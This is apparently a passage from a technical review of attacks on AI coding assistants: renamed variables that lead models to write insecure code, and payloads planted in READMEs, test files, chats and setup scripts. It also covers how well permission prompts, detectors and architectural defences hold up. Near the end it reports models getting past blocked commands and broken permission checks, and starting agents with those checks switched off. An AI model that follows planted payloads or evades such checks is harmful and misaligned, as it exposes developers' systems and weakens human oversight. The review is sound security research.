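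With XOXO, an attacker with commit rights doesn't have to add a vulnerability directly. Reviewers of the attacker's change see only a new name, and the vulnerability arrives later in someone else's commit, so the project's history gives investigators little reason to suspect the renaming. The attack does require more access than posting an issue.

The researchers surveyed seven assistants: GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. All seven automatically gathered code from the file the developer was editing. All except Continue also drew on other files, and Copilot and Cody drew on other projects. None let the developer view, limit or log what the assistant had gathered. These findings describe the products at the time of the survey.

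The researchers also recovered several products' randomness settings by intercepting network traffic. Copilot, Cody and Continue used values between 0 and 0.2, which make a model give nearly the same answer each time. So a renaming that works in the attacker's private copy of the victim's set-up will probably also work on the victim's machine.

### Eight models and three benchmarks

In the main experiment, Štorek and colleagues sent prompts directly to eight models rather than through any of these products. Each prompt contained a Python programming task and three solved tasks chosen at random from the same benchmark. They renamed functions, parameters or variables in the code supplied as context, using an automated search to choose the new names.

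HumanEval+ contains 164 ordinary programming tasks and MBPP+ contains 378. On both, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the new code failed at least one test. The third benchmark, CWEval-Python, has separate tests for function and security, and an attack succeeded there only if the code passed the functional tests but failed a security test.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval-Python | Average queries per vulnerability attack |
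|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 74.2% | 99.0% | 60.3% | 3,077 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 88.4% | 99.6% | 64.4% | 3,128 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 76.9% | 95.3% | 66.7% | 3,143 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 99.9% | 48.9% | 4,059 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 70.8% | 81.3% | 48.3% | 3,962 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 43.5% | 73.2% | 23.1% | 5,927 |

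(GPT-4.1's results come from the more sophisticated of two versions of the search, and the others from the simpler one. On the open models, the sophisticated version raised bug success by at most 8.8 percentage points.)

The paper's headline success rate is 73.20 per cent. It is the mean of the three benchmark averages, two of which concern ordinary bugs:

(78.59 + 88.76 + 52.26) / 3 = 73.20.

The average is 83.67 per cent for the bug benchmarks and 52.26 per cent for vulnerabilities. Weighting the two kinds of harm equally would give an overall average of about 68 per cent. The published averages match the detailed results only if each open model counts twice, once for each version of the search. The double counting makes little difference, since counting every model once, with its better search, gives 84.2 per cent for bugs.

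The vulnerability figures are also based on few tasks. The models' scores before the attack are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that the benchmark has 25 tasks. Claude solved ten of them (40 per cent), so its attack success rate of 40 per cent represents four tasks. DeepSeek Coder 33B's rate of 66.7 per cent represents about eight tasks out of 12.

### What counts as a success

The researchers attacked only tasks that a model had solved correctly. If *N* is the number of those tasks and *F* is the number for which the search found at least one renaming that spoiled the answer, then

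attack success rate = *F* / *N*.

This rate measures how often a search found a damaging renaming within its limit. The chance that any single renaming causes damage could be very low. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, even a one-in-a-thousand chance per renaming would produce at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts about 95 per cent of the time. Attacks that caused ordinary bugs needed far fewer queries, between 20 and 501 on average. A patient attacker can make thousands of queries, so the high rates matter for security, but they don't measure the risk from everyday renaming by honest colleagues.

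Another test, at a higher randomness setting, is harder to interpret. The success rate against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on HumanEval+ rose from about 51 to 99.6 per cent, with an average of 70 queries. Štorek and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness makes models more vulnerable. But at that setting a model sometimes makes mistakes even on an unchanged prompt, and 70 queries give it many chances to do so. The new names may therefore not have caused some of these successes.

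### Missing checks and subtle bugs

The vulnerabilities covered 17 types of weakness. In three cases the researchers examined closely, the model weakened or left out a protective check. GPT-4.1's code no longer rejected line breaks in text bound for a web response header, which can let an attacker add headers. In another task, GPT-4.1 wrote a looser check on the addresses a site could redirect visitors to. Claude left out a step that stops a username from running as code in a web page.

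A missing security check is harder to spot than a suspicious command, because a reviewer has to know that the check belongs there. Many of the ordinary bugs were subtle too. For almost half of the HumanEval+ tasks, at least one attacked model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90 per cent of the tests.

The renamed code had no obvious connection to the resulting flaw. In the redirect case, the search renamed a parameter in a function that saved text to a temporary file. A reviewer would have no reason to connect that edit with a later mistake in handling web addresses.

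The new names might still look odd. Štorek and colleagues used CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 100, to assess how natural the edits were. Most scores were above 96. But a program with one absurd name remains very similar to the original, so a high score doesn't show that the name makes sense. In one published example, a function that builds a welcome message gets a name unrelated to messages. A careful reviewer might well reject it, but the study did not test this with people.

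### The GitHub Copilot demonstration

Štorek and colleagues also tried the attack on GitHub Copilot in VS Code, with an application built on Django, a Python web framework. The developer wanted a feature to search a database of questions. With the original code as context, Copilot used Django's protections against SQL injection. After the researchers renamed one shared variable, Copilot wrote code that put the visitor's text into the database query without those protections.

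The vulnerability appeared consistently across several sessions with Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243, and only when the context contained the renamed variable. It still appeared when the researchers moved the variable to another file and imported it. Since February 2023, Copilot had used an AI-based filter meant to block insecure suggestions as it generated them, but the filter did not stop this vulnerability.

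The researchers reported the problem to GitHub and, after further testing, believed that GitHub had fixed the specific attack. They don't describe the fix, and blocking one attack doesn't show that Copilot now resists other renamings. The demonstration proves that the attack could work in a real product, but it gives no success rate across projects.

### How far the result extends

The measured attacks on code generation all involved single Python functions, and the newest of the eight models dates from April 2025. The context was short. A real assistant might add dozens of files, and the names in them could dilute the effect of one change. Štorek and colleagues expect larger and more relevant contexts to make the attack stronger, but they didn't measure this. Their prompt instructed the models to follow the supplied code's naming conventions and style and to reuse its functions where possible,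 which probably made the names more influential.

Reproducing the victim's context may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. The attacker has to know the assistant and model, predict the request and guess which code the assistant will gather. This is easier when a company standardises on one assistant. But an agent that chooses its own files step by step is less predictable than a completion tool with a fixed prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that an attack may not transfer from one context to another.

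### Tests on 2026 models

The closest thing to a replication came in October 2026. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took incomplete Python files from 31 popular GitHub projects, changed only their names, and asked coding agents to finish the files. They looked for four weaknesses: command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and unsafe deserialisation. The next table gives results for six agents, all using the model Qwen 3.5 27B.

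| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |
| Average | 6.6% | 11.8% | 31.1% |

(Each figure is the share of analysable completions that contained the intended weakness.)

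This comparison measures the effect of ordinary renaming, which XOXO's success rate does not. Misleading names produced the weakness about five times as often as neutral ones, so the meaning of the names mattered, not just the renaming.

The paper also reports a rate of zero for unchanged files, but the researchers had kept only files that never produced the weakness in ten attempts. Ten clean attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent, so the neutral names are a better baseline. The researchers also kept only renamed files that had already produced the weakness once in a trial run. With OpenCode, just 67 files qualified across ten models, from a starting pool of 200. The success rates therefore apply to selected files and would be lower for files chosen at random.

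Success rates varied greatly with the combination of agent and model. Gemma 4 31B wrote the intended weakness in 75.0 per cent of attempts in OpenCode but only 11.8 per cent in Codex. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 33.3 per cent in Claude Code and 8.8 per cent in Codex. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged from 5.0 to 12.0 per cent across three agents. The test did not include the largest model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

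The attacker in this study did not need to know the victim's model. Chang and colleagues gave files prepared with one model to another and checked its completions for command injection. At least one completion contained it for 52 per cent of the model pairs in OpenCode, 73 per cent in Claude Code and 70 per cent in Codex. Counting one success per pair is a lenient measure, but the result weakens the idea that an attacker must copy the victim's set-up exactly.

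XOXO itself succeeded in only 2.1 per cent of cases when the same researchers ran it again. But they limited it to 200 queries, while the original vulnerability attacks averaged about 3,000 to 6,000, so the low figure doesn't show that newer models resist XOXO.

Mahmud and colleagues measured how random changes to code, not chosen by an attacker, affect agents' ability to fix reported bugs. They applied 14 kinds of semantics-preserving transformation, including renaming, to whole repositories. They tested two agents with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and ran each task 20 times on the original code and 20 times on altered versions. The share of bugs fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six of 16 set-ups. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest fall.

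Those tests measured failed repairs, not vulnerabilities, and the average fall combines gains and losses. Still, they suggest that large repositories haven't made agents immune to superficial changes. Unlike a completion tool, an agent can also defend itself by investigating. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 checked the commit history, found that the latest commit had added the strange code and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. A single plausible renaming would be much less conspicuous than that code.

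### Training, scanning and removing names

The XOXO paper reports that attacks still succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time after adversarial fine-tuning, which adds examples of successful attacks to a model's training data. This test used three much smaller models trained to classify C functions as defective or sound, not the eight models that wrote code.

| Classifier | Attack success before | Attack success after |
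|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| CodeT5+ | 97.8% | 87.4% |

The increases may be due to chance. For CodeT5+, the training lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points and made the attack take two and a half times as many queries. The results are discouraging, but they don't show how well the same training would protect a large code-writing model.

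Scanning the renamed file doesn't help, because the file contains no flaw. Chang and colleagues ran seven analysers, three of them based on AI models, on the renamed files, and none reported the intended weaknesses. Scanning the agent's output is more promising. The study counted an attack as successful only when Bandit or Semgrep, two common scanners, found the weakness in the finished code, so running both on new code would have caught every successful attack in the study. XOXO's missing checks could be harder to catch, since its benchmark used security tests to identify them.

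A reminder to avoid vulnerabilities had little effect. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, it lowered NameTrap's average success rate from 22.3 to 19.2 per cent, but the rate rose in 15 of them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the misleading names don't conflict with the reminder, because they make the insecure choice look like an accepted convention of the project.

Another option is to replace names with standard placeholders before the model reads the code. If a normalising step *n* gives the same result for the original and renamed versions,

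*n*(*t*(*U*)) = *n*(*U*),

then the renaming can't affect the model. But the model also loses the help that honest names provide. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models became much worse at explaining a program's purpose without its names, though they could still predict its behaviour fairly well. An assistant that doesn't understand what the surrounding code is for will struggle to extend it. Placeholders also can't replace the names of outside libraries, which the new code has to call correctly.

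Štorek and colleagues also discuss recording where each piece of context came from and processing code from different contributors separately, but they tested neither. A record of sources would help investigators trace a vulnerability back to a renamed variable, but the assistant couldn't use it to detect beforehand that the name was harmful.

### Is it prompt injection without an instruction?

Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection as placing attacker-written text in a model's input so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction. A variable that an attacker renames in a retrieved file fits the placement part of this definition, and it serves the attacker's goal against the user's wishes. But the new name is not an instruction, and the attack can work without the model mistaking it for one.

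XOXO fits the idea of an adversarial example more closely, which in machine learning means an input with a small change that shouldn't affect the correct answer but makes the model err. XOXO's automated search selected names for their effect on the output, and in the published benchmark cases those names convey nothing about the flaw the attacker wants. NameTrap is harder to classify because its names have a meaning that a person could understand. They imply something false about the code, much as a misleading comment does, but they contain no instruction to act on it.

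Both attacks fit the broader definition of indirect prompt injection, which also covers insecure retrieved examples. But a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still use names as evidence. To resist XOXO, it would also have to treat equivalent programs the same way, and to resist NameTrap, it would have to check whether the code justifies the trust that a name implies.

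## What decides whether an agent meets a payload and acts on it?

A planted comment or a renamed variable does nothing if the agent never opens the file that contains it. Over the whole path to a victim, an attack's success rate is the product of three shares:

success rate = *r* × *f* × *t*

Here *r* is the share of sessions in which the agent reads the carrier, *f* is the share of those in which the model follows the payload, and *t* is the share of those in which no permission check, user or reviewer stops the result. With illustrative shares of 5, 80 and 25 per cent, an attack that scores 80 per cent in a laboratory test of compliance succeeds in only 1 per cent of real sessions:

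0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.01

Even a 1 per cent success rate per session can be serious for a popular project. Over 200 independent sessions, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent.

Most published rates cover only part of this product.

| Kind of study | Agent reads the carrier | Model follows the payload | Result gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments or renamed code placed in the prompt | Guaranteed | Measured | Not tested |
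| Poisoned tool descriptions | Guaranteed | Measured | Mostly not tested |
| Poisoned rule files with automatic approval, as in AIShellJack | Guaranteed | Measured | Guaranteed |
| Poisoned knowledge bases | Measured | Measured | Not tested |
| Payloads in repositories that the agent explores | Measured | Measured | Usually guaranteed |
| Tests of permission prompts and code scanners | Assumed | Assumed | Measured |

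Public contests also usually guarantee that the agent meets the payload. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition with 41 scenarios in which the attacker controlled part of an email, file or web page that the agent processed during its task. The chance of meeting a payload can be far lower than the chance of acting on it. In the GitHub study by Nakibly and Babo, one small model followed 19 per cent of the attacks they replayed, but attacks made up only one in 3.3 million posts.

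### Where the payload sits in a repository

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (August 2026) measured separately whether an agent read a payload and whether it acted on it. They collected 100 small open-source projects in ten programming languages and asked the agent to explain what each project's code did and how it was organised. The agent was OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The payload told the agent to run a harmless planted script, whose output confirmed whether it had run.

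For the main test, the researchers put the payload at the start of each project's README and scored the project's structural complexity from 1 to 10.

| Project structure | Sessions | Agent read the README | Agent then complied | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (scores 1–2) | 373 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| Intermediate (3–4) | 450 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Complex (5–7) | 438 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

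The agent nearly always read the README, so most of the difference in success rate came from whether it acted on the payload. Day and colleagues recommend dividing code into small modules as a low-effort defence, but their evidence for this is weak because the payload was in the README rather than in a module, and the projects also differed in language and purpose. How a project divided its logic among files did not significantly predict the success rate. The best predictor was how much of the program's behaviour depended on configuration files.

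The remaining tests used ten of the projects. When the payload was in a source file two folder levels below the root, where most of the code was, the agent read it in 86 per cent of sessions and the attack succeeded in 38 per cent. The success rate fell to 24 per cent at the third level and 8.5 per cent at the fourth, largely because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. This pattern probably depends on the request, since a developer who asks for a bug fix in a deeply nested file sends the agent straight to it.

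The payload's position in the README had little effect on whether an agent read it, but did affect whether the agent complied. Compliance with a plainly worded payload fell from 8 per cent at the start of the file to 2 per cent at the end, while compliance with a differently formatted version rose from 6 to 20 per cent. A scanner therefore has to check the whole file.

A notice in the project's rule file against running scripts from the repository lowered the attack's success rate from 25.7 to 10.2 per cent, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. Day and colleagues caution that an attacker could adapt to the notice. A test repository that happens to contain such a notice will also lower the measured rate, making the agent look safer than it would be elsewhere.

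All these results come from one model, one harness and one payload, and no one had to approve the command. Rates also aren't directly comparable between experiments. With the payload at the start of the README, the attack succeeded in about 26 per cent of sessions in the test of the notice but only about 7 per cent in the test of position.

### How the channel affects compliance

An agent may respond differently to the same request in an email, a file or a chat message. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested this with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can also run code. They installed it on a real server with a cryptocurrency wallet and working test accounts for email and chat, then ran 169 attacks with each of five models.

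| Channel | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Documents on the server | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public notes on GitHub's Gist service | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All channels | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks worked on every model because OpenClaw gave text from any group member the same role as text from its own user, whereas it marked files and web pages as tool output. A developer can correct that label in the harness without waiting for a more resistant model.

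The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of channels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, with 18 successful attacks, but 15 of those came through group chat. In the other channels, three of 154 attacks succeeded. The four repository attacks are the most relevant to coding agents. All four succeeded against four of the models, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

### What the user asks the agent to do

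Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attack fixed and varied the user's side. Their August 2026 study planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories, in two versions, and combined it with four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of skills and rules:

20 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 runs

The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, could run commands without asking. An attack succeeded if the targeted file reached the researchers' server. A language model judged from the transcript whether the agent had recognised and reported the malicious code.

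| Task | Poisoned file | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

(The paper calls the largest gap 4.5-fold, but these figures give a ratio of about 5.3.)

The three tasks with a poisoned test file give the fairest comparison because only the request differed between them. A request to run the tests makes the agent execute the test files, while a request to fix a bug may need only a few of them.

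This payload was ordinary malicious code, which could run without the model reading it, so *r* must be the share of sessions in which the agent executes the carrier. Judging by the paper's figures for runs without added skills, reading the file sometimes protected the user. In the installation task, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 22 runs in which the agent had not read the poisoned file, but in only 37 of the 140 in which it had. The testing task showed the opposite pattern, with the attack succeeding in 12 of 44 runs when the file was unread and 59 of 115 when it was read. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents inspect build configuration for possible errors but treat test files as something to run.

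The wording of the request mattered much less than the task. The success rate was 25.8 per cent for neutral requests, 20.5 per cent for very short ones, 21.1 per cent for vague, chatty ones and 26.5 per cent for ones full of typing errors. Only the short requests differed significantly from the neutral ones, and that result (*p* = 0.036) would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

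The paper gives two conflicting explanations of how short requests affect the agent. One is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poisoned files. The other is that it does less work and stops before running them. The data fit the second explanation better. Short requests produced slightly fewer alerts than neutral ones, and the agent completed 54.7 per cent of tasks with short requests, compared with 62.3 per cent with neutral ones. In one firmware project, it ran two test commands after a short request and six after a neutral one. Writing short requests is therefore a poor defence, since any added safety probably comes from the agent leaving work unfinished.

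Security rules made the agent more likely to notice an attack but not clearly less likely to carry it out. Adding them to ordinary skills raised the share of runs with an alert from 10.1 to 14.8 per cent. The attack success rate fell only from 25.5 to 22.3 per cent, almost the same as with no skills or rules (22.6 per cent). The alert often came after the code had run. Alerts can protect users only if the harness pauses the agent when one appears.

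Other agents were less vulnerable. The attack succeeded in 7.7 per cent of runs for OpenCode with the same GPT-5.4 model and 6.6 per cent for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, both without added skills. Some of this gap may also arise because these agents completed fewer tasks. In the same comparison, Zhu and colleagues recorded task success of 36.8 per cent for Codex, 20.6 per cent for OpenCode and zero for Claude Code, though the zero suggests a fault in the test.

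A developer who asks an agent to test an unfamiliar project is running a stranger's program, so the tests should run in an isolated environment that holds no credentials and can't send data out.

### An ordinary repair that runs an attacker's command

A routine setup problem can lead an agent to an attacker's code even when the user never asks for tests. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI systems. In it, Claude Code was asked to get a newly cloned project working. The agent met a routine error and followed the project's documented fix, which gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

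The project's setup process fetched the harmful command from outside the repository while running, so neither the agent nor someone reading the files would have seen it. The attacker could also change the command later without editing the project.

The payload did not need to be very persuasive here because fixing setup errors was part of the agent's job. The agent could comply without accepting a strange request or abandoning the user's task. A model that refuses suspicious instructions may still run a setup command that looks familiar.

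Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The project did not contain the final command, but it did contain a script that would run whatever it received from outside, and a reviewer or scanner could look for that behaviour. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration without a success rate, and 0DIN offers security products for AI systems.

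### Attacks adapted to the agent

The studies by Day and Zhu and their colleagues used payloads fixed in advance. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) measured what happens when an automated attacker adapts to the project and the agent. The payloads were malicious code that would take effect during normal development work, and the researchers confirmed each success by checking that the code had actually taken effect.

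Simple placement rarely worked for the more conspicuous payloads. On DeepSeek's harness, a baseline that made one attempt without studying the project or the agent succeeded at data theft in 2.9 per cent of cases and never at file destruction. The automated attack raised those rates to 76 and 44 per cent. The next table gives its results on four harnesses, each with its default model.

| Harness and model | Data theft | File destruction | Tampering with data | Backdoor | Overall |
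|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |

These rates are the share of targets for which the attacker eventually found a working version. Across all four harnesses, the attack succeeded on 384 of 536 targets and needed 3,855 trials, or about ten trials per success. A developer who opened one of the attacker's early attempts would usually have been safe, but an attacker can run the trials privately and publish only the version that works.

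The 384 successes make up the benchmark, TrojanBench. When the researchers replayed them on other agents, the average success rate fell to 63 per cent for file destruction, 59 per cent for data theft, 44 per cent for tampering and 36 per cent for backdoors. These rates cover only repositories where the attack had already worked on one agent, so they don't measure how common such repositories are.

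In the replays, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. Changing the model within one harness moved the average rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness for one model moved it by at most 9. Opus 4.8's rate stayed between 27.6 and 29.4 per cent in every harness. Newer versions helped in some model families but not others. Under matched conditions, the rate fell from 55.7 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 28.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did no better than V4-Flash.

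Yang and colleagues' conclusion that model safety outweighs harness safety is too broad, because Zhu and colleagues found GPT-5.4 about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode. The replay also compared the harnesses only as the researchers had set them up, so it doesn't show how much a stricter sandbox or permission policy would help. The researchers left the attack tool and the poisoned repositories out of their public release, which reduces the risk of misuse but makes the results hard for others to check.

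### Whether anything stops the action

Permission prompts are supposed to make *t* small, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of them and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. Most of the accepted commands were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent doesn't show how well people spot a dangerous one.

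Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would reject a dangerous command during a coding session. The researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

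With the invented figures from the start of this section for reading and compliance, the overall success rate would be

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.864 ≈ 3.5 per cent

if the testers made the decision and

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.11 ≈ 0.4 per cent

with the automated check. The real difference could be smaller. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and an attacker could choose a less obvious command. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product as it made the automated check the default.

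Zhao and colleagues added two checks to OpenClaw: a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.3-Codex with these checks, none of the LivePI attacks reached its goal. The rules rarely interrupted ordinary tasks, blocking one of 899 tool calls and sending eight for review. But the researchers had written the rules for these attacks, and they counted an attack as stopped when the system referred it to a person. If that person approved calls as readily as Anthropic's testers did, some of those attacks would go through.

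People may pay more attention to approval prompts when they are rare, but they also need to see what the command will do. In the 0DIN demonstration, the visible command was a normal setup step. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the contents of any script a command calls and anything the script fetches while it runs. Where the harness can't determine that in advance, running the command in isolation limits the damage without relying on the user to recognise the attack.

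## Which defences help against which families?

A defence can keep a payload out of the context, make the model less likely to follow it, or block the resulting action. Researchers built most general defences for agents that handle ordinary text, such as email. Cheng and colleagues say that three of the best known, StruQ, SecAlign and CaMeL, are not aimed at code generation. This gap matters most for insecure code, because an assistant can write it without taking any forbidden action.

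### Training a model to rank its sources

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of the sources that can give a model instructions. In the version that Maloyan and Namiot describe, the system prompt comes first, the user second, and tools and other outside content last. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

StruQ and SecAlign, both from 2025, apply the same idea to a single boundary, the one between instructions and data. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate, reserved parts of the input and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same injected input, teaching it to prefer the answer that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. Maloyan and Namiot cite attack success rates of under 2 per cent for StruQ and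 a fall from 96 to 2 per cent for SecAlign, but those figures don't apply to coding assistants.

Training a model to rank instructions by their source works well against an issue or web page that contains an instruction unrelated to the user's task. It works poorly against a malicious rule file, because the product treats the file as trusted and a model that ranks its sources correctly will still follow it. It doesn't help against a poisoned code example or a renamed variable, because neither contains an instruction to rank.

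Spotlighting sets outside text apart with separators, an encoding or a special mark running through it, and leaves the model unchanged. A version in *INFUSE* (2026) labels each piece of text the agent reads with its source, such as a file, and adds a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data. A harness can do this with any model, using a few extra tokens. But Ye and colleagues found that text in the right style can override such labels. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) tested current defences in interactive environments and found them vulnerable too.

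Deciding which files in a repository to mark as untrusted is also hard. Marking every file would include the team's own rules for the agent, but exempting rule files would leave one of the most effective carriers unmarked.

### What detectors look for

A detector examines material before the model acts on it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a common type, a small model that scores each prompt for risk and rejects any that score above a set threshold. *CoDeL* (2026) describes two others, PromptArmor and MELON. PromptArmor uses a language model to filter the text. MELON runs the task a second time with the user's request masked and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. An action that appears in both probably came from the outside text, since the agent took it even without the request.

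Adaptive attacks have defeated many published detectors. Maloyan and Namiot list six such detectors, which had reported failure rates below 12 per cent but failed at least 78 per cent of the time under adaptive attack.

Even a perfect instruction detector would miss a renamed variable, because the new name contains no instruction. MELON would probably miss it too, because the insecure code appears only when the user asks for the feature.

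CodeSentinel, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, can flag some renamed code because its last stage measures influence. It replaces one item in the context, such as a variable name, with something neutral and checks how much a model's prediction changes. If *X* is the original context, *X*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the context with item *n* neutralised, and π gives the probabilities of the model's next output, the score is

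*s*(*n*) = JSD( π(*X*), π(*X*⁽ⁿ⁾) ).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The filter removes or replaces items whose score exceeds a threshold. It computes the score on a small local model, so it can protect a commercial assistant whose internal probabilities are unavailable. However, a name that affects one model may not affect the other.

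CodeSentinel's F1 score was 0.80 for XOXO and 0.77 for ITGen, both of which substitute names. When the researchers set the thresholds without the attack being tested, the scores fell to 0.67 and 0.63. The other four attacks showed no such drop, so unfamiliar renamings seem to be the hardest to catch. Names in harmless code also influence a model's predictions, which probably makes false alarms hard to avoid.

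The filter also performed worse against three attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, with its score falling from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. The paper calls this score F1 in one place and AUROC in another, but 0.82 matches the filter's AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, so the weakest result is not far above chance.

### Why permissions stop a command but not a suggestion

Suppose an attacker places a payload in an issue to make an agent upload a credentials file. The harness can run the agent under an account without access to the file. A sandbox can confine the agent's commands to the project folder, and a network limit can block every address outside an approved list. An approval prompt lets the user refuse the upload. None of these measures depends on detecting the payload, so they work equally well when it is in a tool description, a rule file or a README.

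Now suppose a developer asks for a search feature, and a misleading comment leads the model to put a visitor's text straight into a database query. The agent edits a file that it has to edit and sends nothing out. The developer approves the change because they asked for the feature. A permission rule considers the action and its target:

permit(write, search.py) = yes.

A sandbox treats a safe query and an unsafe one the same way. Making it stricter doesn't help, because the damage happens after release, when the code runs on the company's servers. A person or a tool has to examine the code itself to catch the flaw.

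Permission checks also have to hold when the agent tries to get round them. In Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses another model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after Auto-review blocks a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 per cent of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the refusal in this test, but in a separate test it looked for a way round other barriers, such as access errors, in 19 per cent of runs.

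Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around broken permission checks in rare cases and, in very rare cases, starting other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An attacker could benefit from the same behaviour, although none was involved in these cases. The limits on an agent therefore need to be enforced in the operating system or the harness, where the agent can't change them.

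### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts which decisions untrusted text can influence. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program as its plan. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before any tool uses it.

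For example, if a user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of an issue, the plan fixes the steps before the assistant reads the issue. An instruction in the issue could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opens a private file. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers email, files, cloud drives and databases.

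Coding tasks are probably harder to separate in this way. An agent can't plan a bug fix in detail until it has read the code and the error message, and both may come from strangers. The agent also bases its code on the surrounding code, so an insecure example could influence what it writes. A policy could stop the finished code from being sent to an unapproved address, but tracking where a value came from doesn't establish whether a database query is safe.

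### Current measurements from developers

Anthropic's September 2026 tests include attacks on coding agents by Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 test scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which inspect tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them. A stronger version of Shade had trained longer and on more varied attacks.

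| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
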